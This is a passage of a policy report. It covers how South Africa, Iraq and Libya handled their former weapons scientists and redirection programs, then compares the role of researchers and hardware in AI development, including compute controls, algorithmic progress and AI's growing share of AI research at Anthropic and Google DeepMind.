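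Wisser and Geiges at first said they had thought the equipment was for purifying water. In September 2007 Wisser pleaded guilty, and the National Prosecuting Authority (2007) announced his conviction on seven counts, including making systems for Libya's centrifuge plant. The IAEA says its technical expertise was crucial in exposing what his company was really doing. According to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, Wisser admitted receiving a €1 million commission and said that Meyer had received 38 million rand, nearly five times as much at the paper's exchange rate.

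Meyer had never worked on the weapons themselves, so his case does not contradict Buys's finding, but it shows how much the finding depends on Buys's definition. Meyer was neither unemployed nor recently laid off, and a survey of dissatisfied weapons staff would not have identified him as a risk. He had moved successfully into private business, the outcome redirection programs are meant to produce, and his business gave him a factory where he could build the system.

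Kelley writes that people and equipment from Circle's magnet project "were marketed to" Khan's network. If true, this would contradict Buys, because Circle's staff fell within Buys's definition. Circle had made magnets of a size and strength suitable for gas centrifuges, although its engineers had little idea what they were for. After the program ended, a private company bought the technology. But an offer to Khan's network does not mean that the network bought anything, and Kelley concludes in the key findings only that the magnet work may have helped Khan. The IAEA has lost most of its records of the 1993 visits, which makes the claim harder to check.

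Buys recommended larger severance packages, clear secrecy rules and a signed promise never to work on nuclear weapons again. The extra severance would have cost a modest amount. If 38 percent of the 400 lost their jobs, as in the survey, that was about 150 people. Raising their average package from 7 weeks' pay to 26 would have cost about as much as employing 55 people for a year. It would have eased hardship and removed the grievance behind the 1994 threat, but it would not have applied to Meyer, who had resigned more than a decade earlier.

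After the Khan case, Buys argued in a paper summarized by the Nautilus Institute that laws alone could not prevent illegal nuclear trade and that the IAEA should keep an international register of people and organizations with nuclear skills. Such a register could have included Tradefin. But in Buys's own model, recruiters need the names and whereabouts of former weapons staff, which a leaked register would provide.

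### Project Coast and Wouter Basson

South Africa also had a secret chemical and biological weapons program, Project Coast, which it wound down between 1990 and 1994. *Paths to Disarmament* (Purkitt and Burgess 2013) describes the program as new and sophisticated when it began in the 1980s. It posed a different problem from the nuclear program because much of foreign governments' concern was about one man, Wouter Basson, the military doctor who ran it. Basson left the armed forces in 1993 and later traveled to Libya. In 1994 the United States and Britain told the South African government that they were concerned about proliferation to Libya.

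In 1995 Nelson Mandela's government rehired Basson as a military doctor, which gave him a salary and made him easier to watch. Retaining this one expert was a more direct response than a court order to the fear that he would work abroad. No public evidence establishes that he gave Libya any weapons knowledge, so it is impossible to say whether the job prevented anything. The job also could not undo any disclosures he might have made on earlier trips. Rehiring someone because of his foreign contacts gives other former weapons scientists a reason to seek similar contacts.

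## Iraqi and Libyan experts after 2003

South Africa's government stayed in power while it let its weapons staff go, but in Iraq the American-led invasion of March 2003 ended the regime that had employed the country's weapons scientists. The occupation authorities then broke up the organizations where they worked. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs in December 2003, and its government lasted until 2011. Iraq had trained experts but little equipment, while Libya had bought equipment that few of its own people could use.

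### How Saddam Hussein kept his scientists

Iraq's nuclear program had several thousand staff when it ended in early 1991. Bombing had wrecked most of its main sites, and inspectors soon oversaw the destruction of much of the surviving equipment. *Nuclear*, part of the 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, the US team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, describes how the regime kept the program's staff.

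From about 1992, Iraq moved many nuclear scientists to related jobs in the Military Industrialization Commission, the consortium of state companies that also employed the chemical weapons experts. It stopped them from leaving their jobs or the country, and in the late 1990s it gave large pay raises to staff at the commission and the atomic energy commission. Saddam wanted the nuclear scientists kept together "in order to pool their skills and have them available when needed". Two scientists who had worked on uranium enrichment also kept documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative, because they expected the work to resume.

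The survey group found that the new jobs helped the scientists maintain their weapons knowledge, but also that the program's "intellectual capital decayed" after 1991. Both findings can be true if related work slows the loss of tacit knowledge without stopping it. Some scientists worked on lasers or an electromagnetic gun, but the group found no sign of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear program, so the scientists would have had little practice in the most specialized skills.

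Missile designers had more practice, because the United Nations let Iraq keep short-range missiles. According to a news story summarized by OODA Loop (2004), the engineer Modher Tamimi designed and built a new missile, the Al Samoud, during the four years UN inspectors were out of the country. The inspectors returned in late 2002, found that its range was slightly over the limit, and crushed the missiles. The Al Samoud is the clearest evidence that the experts Iraq retained could still produce a weapon when they had permission and a factory.

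### The occupation orders

The Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed Iraq until June 2004, ended this system with three orders. Order 1 banned high-ranking members of Saddam's Ba'ath Party, including senior weapons experts, from government jobs. Orders 2 and 75 disbanded the atomic energy commission and "realigned" the companies of the Military Industrialization Commission.

A new science ministry later hired most of the atomic energy staff. But as Smallwood and Liimatainen recount, the authority transferred about 50,000 employees of the military consortium to the Finance Ministry, which paid them little and gave them essentially nothing to do. Most had made civilian goods or conventional arms and knew nothing about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but the group included most of Iraq's experts on those weapons.

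Looters had already stripped Iraq's factories and laboratories, taking even doors and electrical wiring. An American official offering a grant there would have had to find the scientist and then rebuild the workplace. At Arzamas-16, an unpaid scientist still had a laboratory and a director, so the ISTC could pay an existing team to do civilian work there.

Finding the scientists was hard. Saddam's government had given UN inspectors a list of about 500 experts, but it was incomplete and padded with people who had never worked on such weapons. Jonathan Tucker, a former UN inspector, estimated that more than a thousand people with doctorates had trained in weapons work, according to Jaffe's *US sponsors Iraqi scientists*. Even if all of them were among the 50,000 idle employees, they would have made up only about one in fifty.

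Many scientists also had good reason to avoid Americans. The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq* (2003) reports that the State Department could not approach them while the Pentagon was hunting for them, and that the Pentagon had detained and interrogated many. Hunter and Salama report in *Iraq's WMD Scientists in the Crossfire* (2006) that the coalition held the biologist Huda Ammash for more than two and a half years and released her without charge. In early 2004 it returned the body of Mohammad al-Izmerly, a chemistry professor, with a certificate stating that he had died of natural causes. His family requested an autopsy, which found that he had died of a brainstem injury, most likely from a blow to the head.

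### The science center in Baghdad

In December 2003, nine months after the invasion, the State Department announced a two-year program for Iraqi weapons experts. Its goals, according to *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts* (Boucher, 2003), were to keep the experts from helping "countries of concern" and to employ them in rebuilding Iraq. An Iraqi International Center for Science and Industry, loosely modeled on the ISTC, would choose and fund their projects.

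A State Department official and two American scientists arrived in Baghdad the next month. They had no office and knew little about who had worked on weapons. The Pentagon and the occupation authority gave them limited help, and bringing in money was hard because almost no banks were working. By June they had opened an office outside the fortified Green Zone and recruited about a dozen senior Iraqi scientists to vet new members and review proposals. They also recruited the former head of the Iraqi directorate that had compiled the list for the UN, who knew the weapons staff well. Forty more experts had joined by then.

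The first American staff then left, and for two months nobody replaced them. Smallwood, a biologist, arrived in August 2004 as the center's first executive director. Most members had never used the Internet and very few had written a grant proposal, so he and his staff ran workshops on basic skills. Over the next year membership passed 120. Iraqi ministries hired about two dozen members for their technical skills, and universities hired a few. Most of the others remained unemployed and lived on the center's stipend.

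The program had $2 million from an American emergency fund. Its planners also expected $20 million in further American money and $37.5 million from Iraq's oil revenues, but neither sum arrived. The program therefore had about 3 percent of the money its planners had expected. Even if it had divided the entire $2 million among 120 members, each would have received less than $17,000 in total.

Smallwood and Liimatainen think the number of announced programs was part of the problem. Several agencies had plans with overlapping goals, so people in Washington assumed the work was well funded, and for the first few years the White House did not ask Congress for new money. Hunter and Salama cite occupation plans to spend $102 million to $113 million on Iraqi weapons experts between 2003 and 2006, which makes the misunderstanding plausible.

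Without the money, the center could not fund any of its members' large proposals, which included water treatment plants and the reopening of pesticide factories. The pesticide plan would have needed close supervision, because Saddam's regime had kept its chemical weapons experts at a pesticide company. For most members, the program's stipend helped them stay in Iraq and in touch with the center, but it did not give them civilian work. Many were too frightened to look for a job.

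A separate US Energy Department program had spent about $2.7 million and approved 29 projects by May 2007, on subjects such as radon exposure and salt-tolerant wheat, according to GAO. Officials at the American laboratory in charge of most of the projects acknowledged that few had any commercial potential.

### Threats, recruiters and flight

David Kay, who led the Iraq Survey Group until January 2004, said that one scientist was killed immediately after talking to his team and that another survived being shot six times. Insurgents also threatened some experts who worked with the Americans, and some died. But gunmen were killing academics of all kinds. In September 2005 Iraq's higher education ministry counted 146 professors murdered in two years, and the victims of such attacks included teachers of Arabic and history. Kay thought many kidnappers just wanted ransom. A chemical weapons expert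 in Baghdad could be in danger because of past work, American contacts or apparent wealth.

Insurgents also sought to recruit these experts, starting early in the insurgency and continuing for years. In 2006 the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq publicly asked weapons scientists to join, telling them, "We are in dire need of you." The group would have had less reason to make a public appeal if it had already found enough experts.

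The evidence about recruitment by foreign governments is thin. Tamimi, the missile designer, was reported in November 2003 to have fled to Iran. The following month he gave a journalist three interviews, which makes it less likely that he was secretly building missiles in Tehran but does not rule out that he had gone there. Tucker told The Christian Science Monitor that important scientists had already left for Syria, Sudan and other countries. According to an article reposted by Loewenstein, a journalist, nobody was tracking how many had gone. The former nuclear chief, Ja'afar Dhia Ja'afar, is known to have moved to the United Arab Emirates.

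John Bolton, a senior State Department official, told Congress in June 2003 that these experts were the biggest threat remaining from Iraq's weapons programs. Kay and Scott Ritter, another former inspector, disagreed. Kay argued that a government seeking nuclear help would do better to approach A. Q. Khan's network, and Ritter thought the Iraqis had never produced anything advanced enough to be worth passing on. Their arguments are convincing for a state like Iran, which already had capable scientists, but less so for an insurgent group, which could have used someone who knew how to make an old-fashioned chemical weapon.

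Kay nevertheless said in the Arms Control Association's *Energy Department to Aid Iraqi Scientists* (2004) that U.S. efforts to keep experts from leaving Iraq had been "much slower" than they should have been. There were reasons to keep them there even if they posed no threat abroad. Ja'afar, for example, had helped rebuild oil refineries and the electricity supply after the 1991 war.

David Albright, also a former inspector, proposed the opposite in 2004, urging Washington to get the scientists out of Iraq. On March 20, 2003, a day after the American attack began, the US Senate had unanimously passed a bill to admit up to 500 Iraqi weapons scientists and their families as permanent residents, according to Agres in *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists*. The scientists had to share what they knew about Saddam's programs, so the bill was mainly a way to find weapons. It still needed House approval.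 The United States later brought in some Iraqis with crucial skills, but its programs mostly tried to find the scientists work in Iraq.

### The replacement program and its lessons

The State Department eventually closed the science center, ended the stipends and set up an Iraqi Scientist Engagement Program. The new program began to expand to many more people and offer more research grants and fellowships in 2009, which was very late for the experts who had lost their jobs in 2003. The Energy Department's program also continued. *Middle East & North Africa Science & Technology Engagement Program* (Betsill, 2011) lists one-year research grants of $15,000 to $50,000, and up to $100,000 for small businesses in fields such as solar energy and fire-resistant building materials.

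Smallwood and Liimatainen draw three main lessons. The first is to keep a reserve team of scientists who have other jobs but can leave them at short notice in a crisis. For most of the first year, one American in Baghdad ran the Iraqi program alongside other embassy duties. The second is to set up a reserve fund for redirection, because a normal budget request takes 18 to 24 months to produce money. The emergency fund that supplied the $2 million was for short jobs, such as removing nuclear material from an abandoned warehouse. The third is to have one office lead all American redirection work and advocate for its budget.

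As the center's former director, Smallwood knew its problems firsthand but also had a reason to blame Washington for them. These reforms could prevent failures like the missing money and the two-month gap. It is less clear that better funding would have saved the center. A rebuilt factory full of former weapons experts would have been a conspicuous target, and members who were afraid to take any job would probably have been afraid to work there. The authors answer that others are often most likely to recruit or coerce experts in places too dangerous for a redirection program.

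### The weapon design nobody in Libya could assess

In 1997 Libya obtained 20 complete centrifuges and parts for another 200 from Khan's network. It later ordered 10,000 machines of a more advanced type, and in 2001 or 2002 the network supplied drawings and manuals for a nuclear weapon. Libyan officials told international inspectors that they had not checked whether the weapon design was credible, because nobody in the country was competent to do so. *Disarming Libya*, a briefing for the US Congress (Squassoni and Feickert, 2004), cites this account from the inspectors' report of February 2004.

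The officials wanted better relations with the West, so they had a motive to make the program look harmless. But other evidence supports their account. Inspectors confirmed that work on the weapon itself had not begun. Libya had set up three groups of linked centrifuges but had finished only the smallest, which had nine machines.

Libya had long been able to buy nuclear technology that it could not use. In 1986 it received a uranium conversion plant in portable modules, which it left in storage until 1998, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich's *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (2013) gives two more examples. Libya turned down Khan's first offer of enrichment technology in 1984 because it could not yet use it. At about the same time it hired a European centrifuge expert, who left in 1991 or 1992, reportedly without getting a single machine to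 work.

SAIIA (2021), a South African research institute, puts the number of Libyan experts at the Tajura nuclear center at around 750 in 1984, but American intelligence thought a year later that they still depended largely on about 200 Soviet specialists. Stephen Meyer's test for skilled nuclear engineers was three years of running a research reactor. It would have given a badly misleading result for Libya, which would have passed by 1984 because Tajura's reactor had started up in 1981.

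### Why both programs failed

In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) traces Libya's shortage of experts to how Muammar Gaddafi governed. Both he and Saddam weakened state institutions to keep power in their own hands. Gaddafi dismantled most of Libya's institutions in the 1970s, and the state could not educate enough scientists and engineers. It hired foreigners instead, including Egyptians, some of whom went on strike in 1977 and apparently won better conditions. Libyan scientists often failed to come to work, but the regime had too few to fire them easily. Some laboratory equipment broke and nobody could repair it, and staff left other equipment in its boxes because they feared the unstable electricity supply would damage it.

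Saddam had more scientists, but they worked in a bloated state whose agencies competed and blamed one another. In 1985 the leading nuclear scientists promised him a breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the deadline, and they eventually blamed an agency run by his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the program. Kamil ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and other countries. According to the Iraq Survey Group, German engineers also brought European centrifuge designs to Baghdad in 1988. By early 1991 Iraq had one centrifuge running on a test stand.

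Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, and that Libya never came close to having them. Her forecast for Iraq is bold because the program had one working centrifuge, though Iraq was also starting up a large plant that used a different enrichment method.

Braut-Hegghammer's account differs from that of Hymans, who blames rulers for meddling in technical decisions. She finds that scientists in Iraq and Libya usually ran the programs without interference, and that neither country's ruler understood enough to know how badly the programs were going.

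VCDNP (2017), an institute in Vienna that hosted a seminar with her, reports that she also argued that neither leader made the bomb his top priority. This matters particularly for Libya, because a ruler who cared more might have trained more people. According to Egyptians who worked at Tajura in the 1970s, the regime needed persuading even to send students abroad. Those who went came back highly capable and understood what a weapons project would require, but there were too few of them to run one.

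### Redirecting Libya's scientists

In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed extending the American programs for former Soviet weapons scientists to Libya. Britain led the effort at first and began gathering information on the relevant people, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Praises Libya for Disarmament Efforts*. The new program used American staff and money that the Baghdad center needed.

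The Libyan government made clear that it would go on paying its scientists, so the US Energy Department concentrated on converting the places where they worked. Libya had merged the Tajura center with its desalination and solar energy centers in 2003, as NTI's *Libya Nuclear Facilities* describes. The Americans helped the staff there move into research on desalination and water chemistry, with a pilot desalination plant and training in Libya and the United States. Other projects involved nuclear medicine and oil and gas production.

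Badr, writing for the news site SciDev.Net in 2011, put American support at $2 million a year. Little of the Energy Department's share reached Libya in the early years. By May 2007 the department had spent about $934,000 on five projects there, and 97 percent of that went to its own laboratories. The remaining $24,000 or so came to about $120 for each of the 200 Libyans the department estimated had dangerous knowledge. The small sum matters less than it would have in Russia, since the Libyans already had salaries and the laboratories could provide training. But a program that small could have had little influence on most of them.

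American officials had less access to experts from Libya's chemical weapons program than to those from its nuclear and biological programs, which had achieved less. In 2011 a State Department official told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fox News, that Gaddafi had given the Americans fairly free access to his nuclear scientists and research biologists, but that minders monitored and censored interviews with chemical weapons experts. Libya's nuclear program had made limited progress and its biological work had barely moved beyond laboratory research, but the country had produced tons of mustard agent and used chemical weapons against Chad in 1987.

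Cooperation also worsened as Libya grew unhappy with what it had received in return. Braut-Hegghammer writes in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that many of the officials she interviewed in 2005 and 2006 already felt cheated. In 2009 Libya temporarily blocked the removal of its last weapons-grade uranium. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam complained at the time that American aid was too slow and too narrow.

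The United States suspended the program when civil war broke out in 2011. Robert Joseph, who had led the American negotiations in 2003, warned that Libya's nuclear experts could be very useful to a country such as Syria. Nuclear specialists from the region told Badr there was little to fear. One said Libya's nuclear program had employed "not more than 20 scientists". Others said the most notable scientists had joined organizations such as the IAEA, some with serious experience were in the United States, and foreign staff had moved to the United Arab Emirates' civilian nuclear program. Robert Kelley, the American who had also inspected South Africa's sites, said the Libyans had worked only on the mechanics of centrifuges and lacked the knowledge of explosives needed to build a weapon.

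These assurances are fairly persuasive about nuclear weapons, but they do not cover the chemical weapons experts. The State Department official said the United States had found no direct evidence that anyone had been recruited for illicit weapons work. Yet more than seven years after the program was announced, the United States was still drawing up a list of the key researchers it needed to locate. A few scientists, including biological weapons experts, had recently got back in touch. Libya's interim government had expressed interest in reviving the program but had not formally agreed.

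Later evidence comes mostly from Tajura. The reactor there shut down in 2013 and is awaiting decommissioning, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *IRT-1 Research Reactor Decommissioning* (Ben Nail and Haj, 2023) gives a preliminary plan for the work. Two of the center's engineers wrote it, so the center still had nuclear staff more than a decade after Gaddafi fell. Much less is known about what happened to the chemical weapons experts.

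### Comparing the two countries

| | Iraq | Libya |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Several thousand nuclear staff in 1991 | About 200 people with knowledge of any of these weapons, by an American estimate |
| Enrichment equipment | Mostly lost to bombs and inspectors from 1991 | 20 complete centrifuges, parts for 200 and an order for 10,000 |
| Early work on centrifuges | One running on a test stand after three to four years | None running after at least seven years |
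| End of the nuclear program | War and inspections in 1991 | Agreement in 2003 |
| Support for the experts afterward | State jobs until 2003, then little pay or work | State salaries until at least 2007 |

Comparing Iraq and Libya suggests that equipment is of little use to a state without people who can run it. Both countries brought in European centrifuge experts in the 1980s, but only Iraq had a working centrifuge by 1991. Iraq's missile work suggests that a team can return to building weapons if the government keeps its members together and lets them practice.

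Removing Libya's equipment was also much easier than keeping track of its experts. American officials flew out the first 55,000 pounds of documents and components in January 2004, a month after the agreement. They finished the removal by September, but the United States was still trying to find the experts in 2011.

But Iraq and Libya differed in too many ways for the comparison to show that experts matter more than equipment. Iraq received more foreign help, including several German engineers and contracts with European companies. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, a weak state caused both Libya's shortage of experts and many of its other failures, so more experts might have achieved little there. The contrast is also weaker because Iraq's experts made progress only after Kamil began buying foreign equipment and designs.

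Neither Libya nor Iraq completed its nuclear program. Inspectors thought in late 2003 that Libya was three to four years from starting up its centrifuge plant, though it still had to find the staff. It had hired Egyptian and Soviet specialists before and might have hired Pakistanis next. The outcome would then have depended on the purchased equipment, with foreigners supplying the skill. After 1991, Saddam gave ending sanctions priority over rebuilding Iraq's nuclear program, so nobody can tell how quickly his scientists could have rebuilt it.

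The two cases are even weaker evidence about redirection, because the Iraqi center never received most of its money and Libya's scientists would have received their salaries without American help. There is no well-documented case of an expert from either country later building weapons for another government, but the United States did not know where many of these experts were.

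## How much AI capability rests on researchers and how much on hardware

Libya had few people who could run its centrifuges, while Iraq after 1991 still had the experts but hardly any machines. An AI developer also needs both equipment and experts. Outsiders can study how much each matters a little more easily in AI than in a secret weapons program, because economists can at least estimate what AI companies pay to rent chips and hire researchers.

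### The inputs to an AI model

Building an advanced AI model takes compute, algorithms, data and people. Developers use compute to test new ideas, train the final model and run it afterward. The algorithms include the model's design and the procedure for training it. The data are the text, images and other examples the model learns from. People invent the algorithms, choose the data and decide which experiments get compute.

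*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor, data and each use of compute as possible bottlenecks, and notes that a shortage of one matters most when the others cannot make up for it. Economists disagree about data. Some argue that most new algorithms get more out of the same data, in which case data need not run short.

### The case for limiting hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, makes an early case for controlling compute. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors can find it. A government can keep chips from a buyer much more easily than it can an algorithm or a trained model. Computing power is also easy to measure and report.

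A few companies dominate the main steps of chipmaking. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits on these chips. A handful of governments can therefore restrict the supply for everyone else.

Expertise has none of these properties. Anyone counting a country's best AI researchers would have to rely on indirect signs, such as publications and job titles, as Stephen Meyer did with nuclear engineers.

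The case for limiting chips is strongest for the largest AI systems. Inspectors would have little chance of finding research that fits on a few chips in an ordinary server room. A limit on chips also controls capability only indirectly, and the same chips can produce a better model each year.

### How better algorithms weaken a hardware limit

Economists and computer scientists measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match the performance of an old one. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency for language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill later argued that a bias in the data might have inflated the total about tenfold.

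*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives faster rates of progress, a factor of about four to eight a year, depending on the measure and on which family of models sets the scale. The uncertainty is large, with one 95 percent confidence interval running from 1 (no progress) to 10.

If better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model fivefold each year, a developer that lost half its chips could train an equally good model after about five months. If a government capped training compute just below what a particular model required, that model would need only a twenty-fifth as much compute two years later. Both calculations assume that researchers keep improving their methods at the same pace after the chips are lost or the cap takes effect.

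DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed how much skilled people can do with restricted hardware. In December 2024 it reported training its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia chips designed to comply with American export limits. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, roughly a tenth of what Meta had reported for a comparable model that year. DeepSeek did not count its earlier experiments, however, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said a few months before that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

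Employees who leave a company can take the knowledge behind such gains with them, as Zippe took his knowledge of the centrifuge out of the Soviet Union. AI companies think some of this knowledge is valuable. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The staff who produced that information still know it, even when it is kept out of a report.

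### Why new methods need large computers

The argument that AI capability rests on researchers is weaker if new methods save much compute only for developers who already have a lot of it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain had come from. They removed one improvement at a time from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance.

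Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference. The separate gains multiply to about 22, but the measured gain from using all the improvements at once was only about 8, so their effects partly overlapped. Other improvements that the team looked up in the literature added less than another factor of ten. The total at small scale was therefore under 100, far below 22,000.

Much of the rest came from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. It becomes more useful as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues found that it needed about 8 times less compute than the older design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, they could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor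 of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed a factor of 3.7.

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading commercial models, so the figures for 2023 depend heavily on extrapolation. If they are roughly right, a researcher's ideas become much less useful when the researcher moves to a country with few chips. Limiting hardware would also slow some of the algorithmic progress that might otherwise make the limit less effective. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, and suggest that this growth, more than a steady flow of new ideas, may explain much of the measured algorithmic progress.

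*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that methods improve at the same rate at every scale, because there was too little data to test this. Its estimate of a four- to eightfold improvement each year may therefore not apply to a developer with tightly limited compute.

### Whether researchers and compute can replace each other

A company that loses researchers but keeps its chips might try to compensate by running more experiments, while one that loses chips might plan its experiments more carefully. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, and above 1 they replace each other fairly easily.

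Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how readily AI companies substitute compute for staff, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests the two are substitutes. The first estimate was 2.58, meaning that when pay rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.58 percent more compute per employee.

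The second estimate accounted for the growth of the models. A test on a tiny model may not predict what will work on a huge one, so researchers need some experiments close to full size, which cost more as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that estimate, hiring more researchers without running more large experiments would achieve nothing.

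The data cannot show which estimate is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu had a single report of how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. Using a fixed ratio particularly weakens the second estimate because, as they acknowledge, it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

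Gundlach and colleagues' results give some reason to prefer the second estimate for major advances. If an idea shows most of its value only at large scale, researchers may not recognize it by thinking carefully about small experiments. Waldinger found that German science departments suffered more from losing scientists than from losing buildings, but probably few of those departments depended on equipment as heavily as an AI company does.

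*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, takes a position between the two estimates. Redwood guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress, and it reads another group's forecasting model as implying about eight times. These are informed guesses, but they fit the common view in the field that researchers and hardware both matter and that adding only one brings diminishing returns.

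### The engineers behind the chips

Hardware limits also depend on people, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips may learn to make them. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The same rule required "US persons" to get a license before helping Chinese plants develop or produce advanced chips. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, so the rule could apply even when the equipment they worked on contained nothing American.

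The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies that month. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. An engineer who maintained a machine in a Chinese plant had to stop, even though the machine was already installed and working.

The rule did not cover Chinese citizens who had learned the trade at foreign companies. Reuters reported in December 2025 (*How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips*) that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in Shenzhen. This type of machine prints the finest circuits. Recruits received large signing bonuses, and at least one worked under a false name. The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working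 chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

Reuters' sources said the work would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML staff. The team also had parts from older ASML machines, so its progress does not show what the engineers could have done with their knowledge alone. The sources are unnamed, and a prototype is far from a machine a factory can run every day. Still, the account suggests that a few experienced engineers could shorten how long an equipment ban works.

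These engineers resemble weapons scientists more than AI researchers do. They build physical machines to extremely fine tolerances, and much of their skill comes from having made particular parts work. A government that relies on hardware limits therefore has reason to care where a small group of experts goes after leaving a company.

### AI that does AI research

Since 2025 AI has taken over a growing share of AI researchers' work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed ways to track this. According to IT Home's *Claude Already Leads 26% of Anthropic's Internal AI R&D* (2026), a Chinese news report on the main results, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most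 of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation, so the company was using its own product to grade its own work. The figures also don't show how much each part of the work mattered. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still have little part in the decisions that determine whether a new model succeeds.

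People still make most of the decisions about what to work on, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In one project, two researchers spent about a week on an AI safety problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic also argues that large-scale progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly, which would make compute more important as AI takes over the other work.

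*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can plan experiments as well as human experts. It used eight research problems, such as selecting data for training a language model, and 24 experts, at least two per problem. Each expert or AI model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI programmer wrote all the code. Each had 40 hours on a single chip. The study then compared the chip time each model needed to reach a given score with the time the best expert on that problem needed.

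The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months. The study shows one way judgment can replace hardware, since a researcher who picks experiments twice as well needs half the time on the same chip.

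The problems were small, and a program could score each solution in minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. Neither the AI solutions nor the experts' solutions contained a truly new component. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether AI can choose a problem worth solving, or run the large experiments that matter most in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

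METR studied the effect on a whole company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and the gain came mainly from AI helping human researchers.

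When METR included other developers' models, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times. One of METR's two explanations for the difference was that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Most of the key evidence is redacted, so readers have to take much of the judgment on trust. METR had no evident reason to exaggerate, since Anthropic gave it free use of its models but no other compensation.

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported in October that the company had seen no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One of its new models had scored above the trend, but the company credited more compute and organizational investment. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's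 leaders, said the following month that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The company's view may therefore be changing.

Both companies could be right about themselves. If large experiments are the bottleneck at Google DeepMind, writing code faster would do little for its overall progress. The measurements also differed, since Google DeepMind tracked its own index of model capability and METR used Anthropic's.

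### A worked illustration

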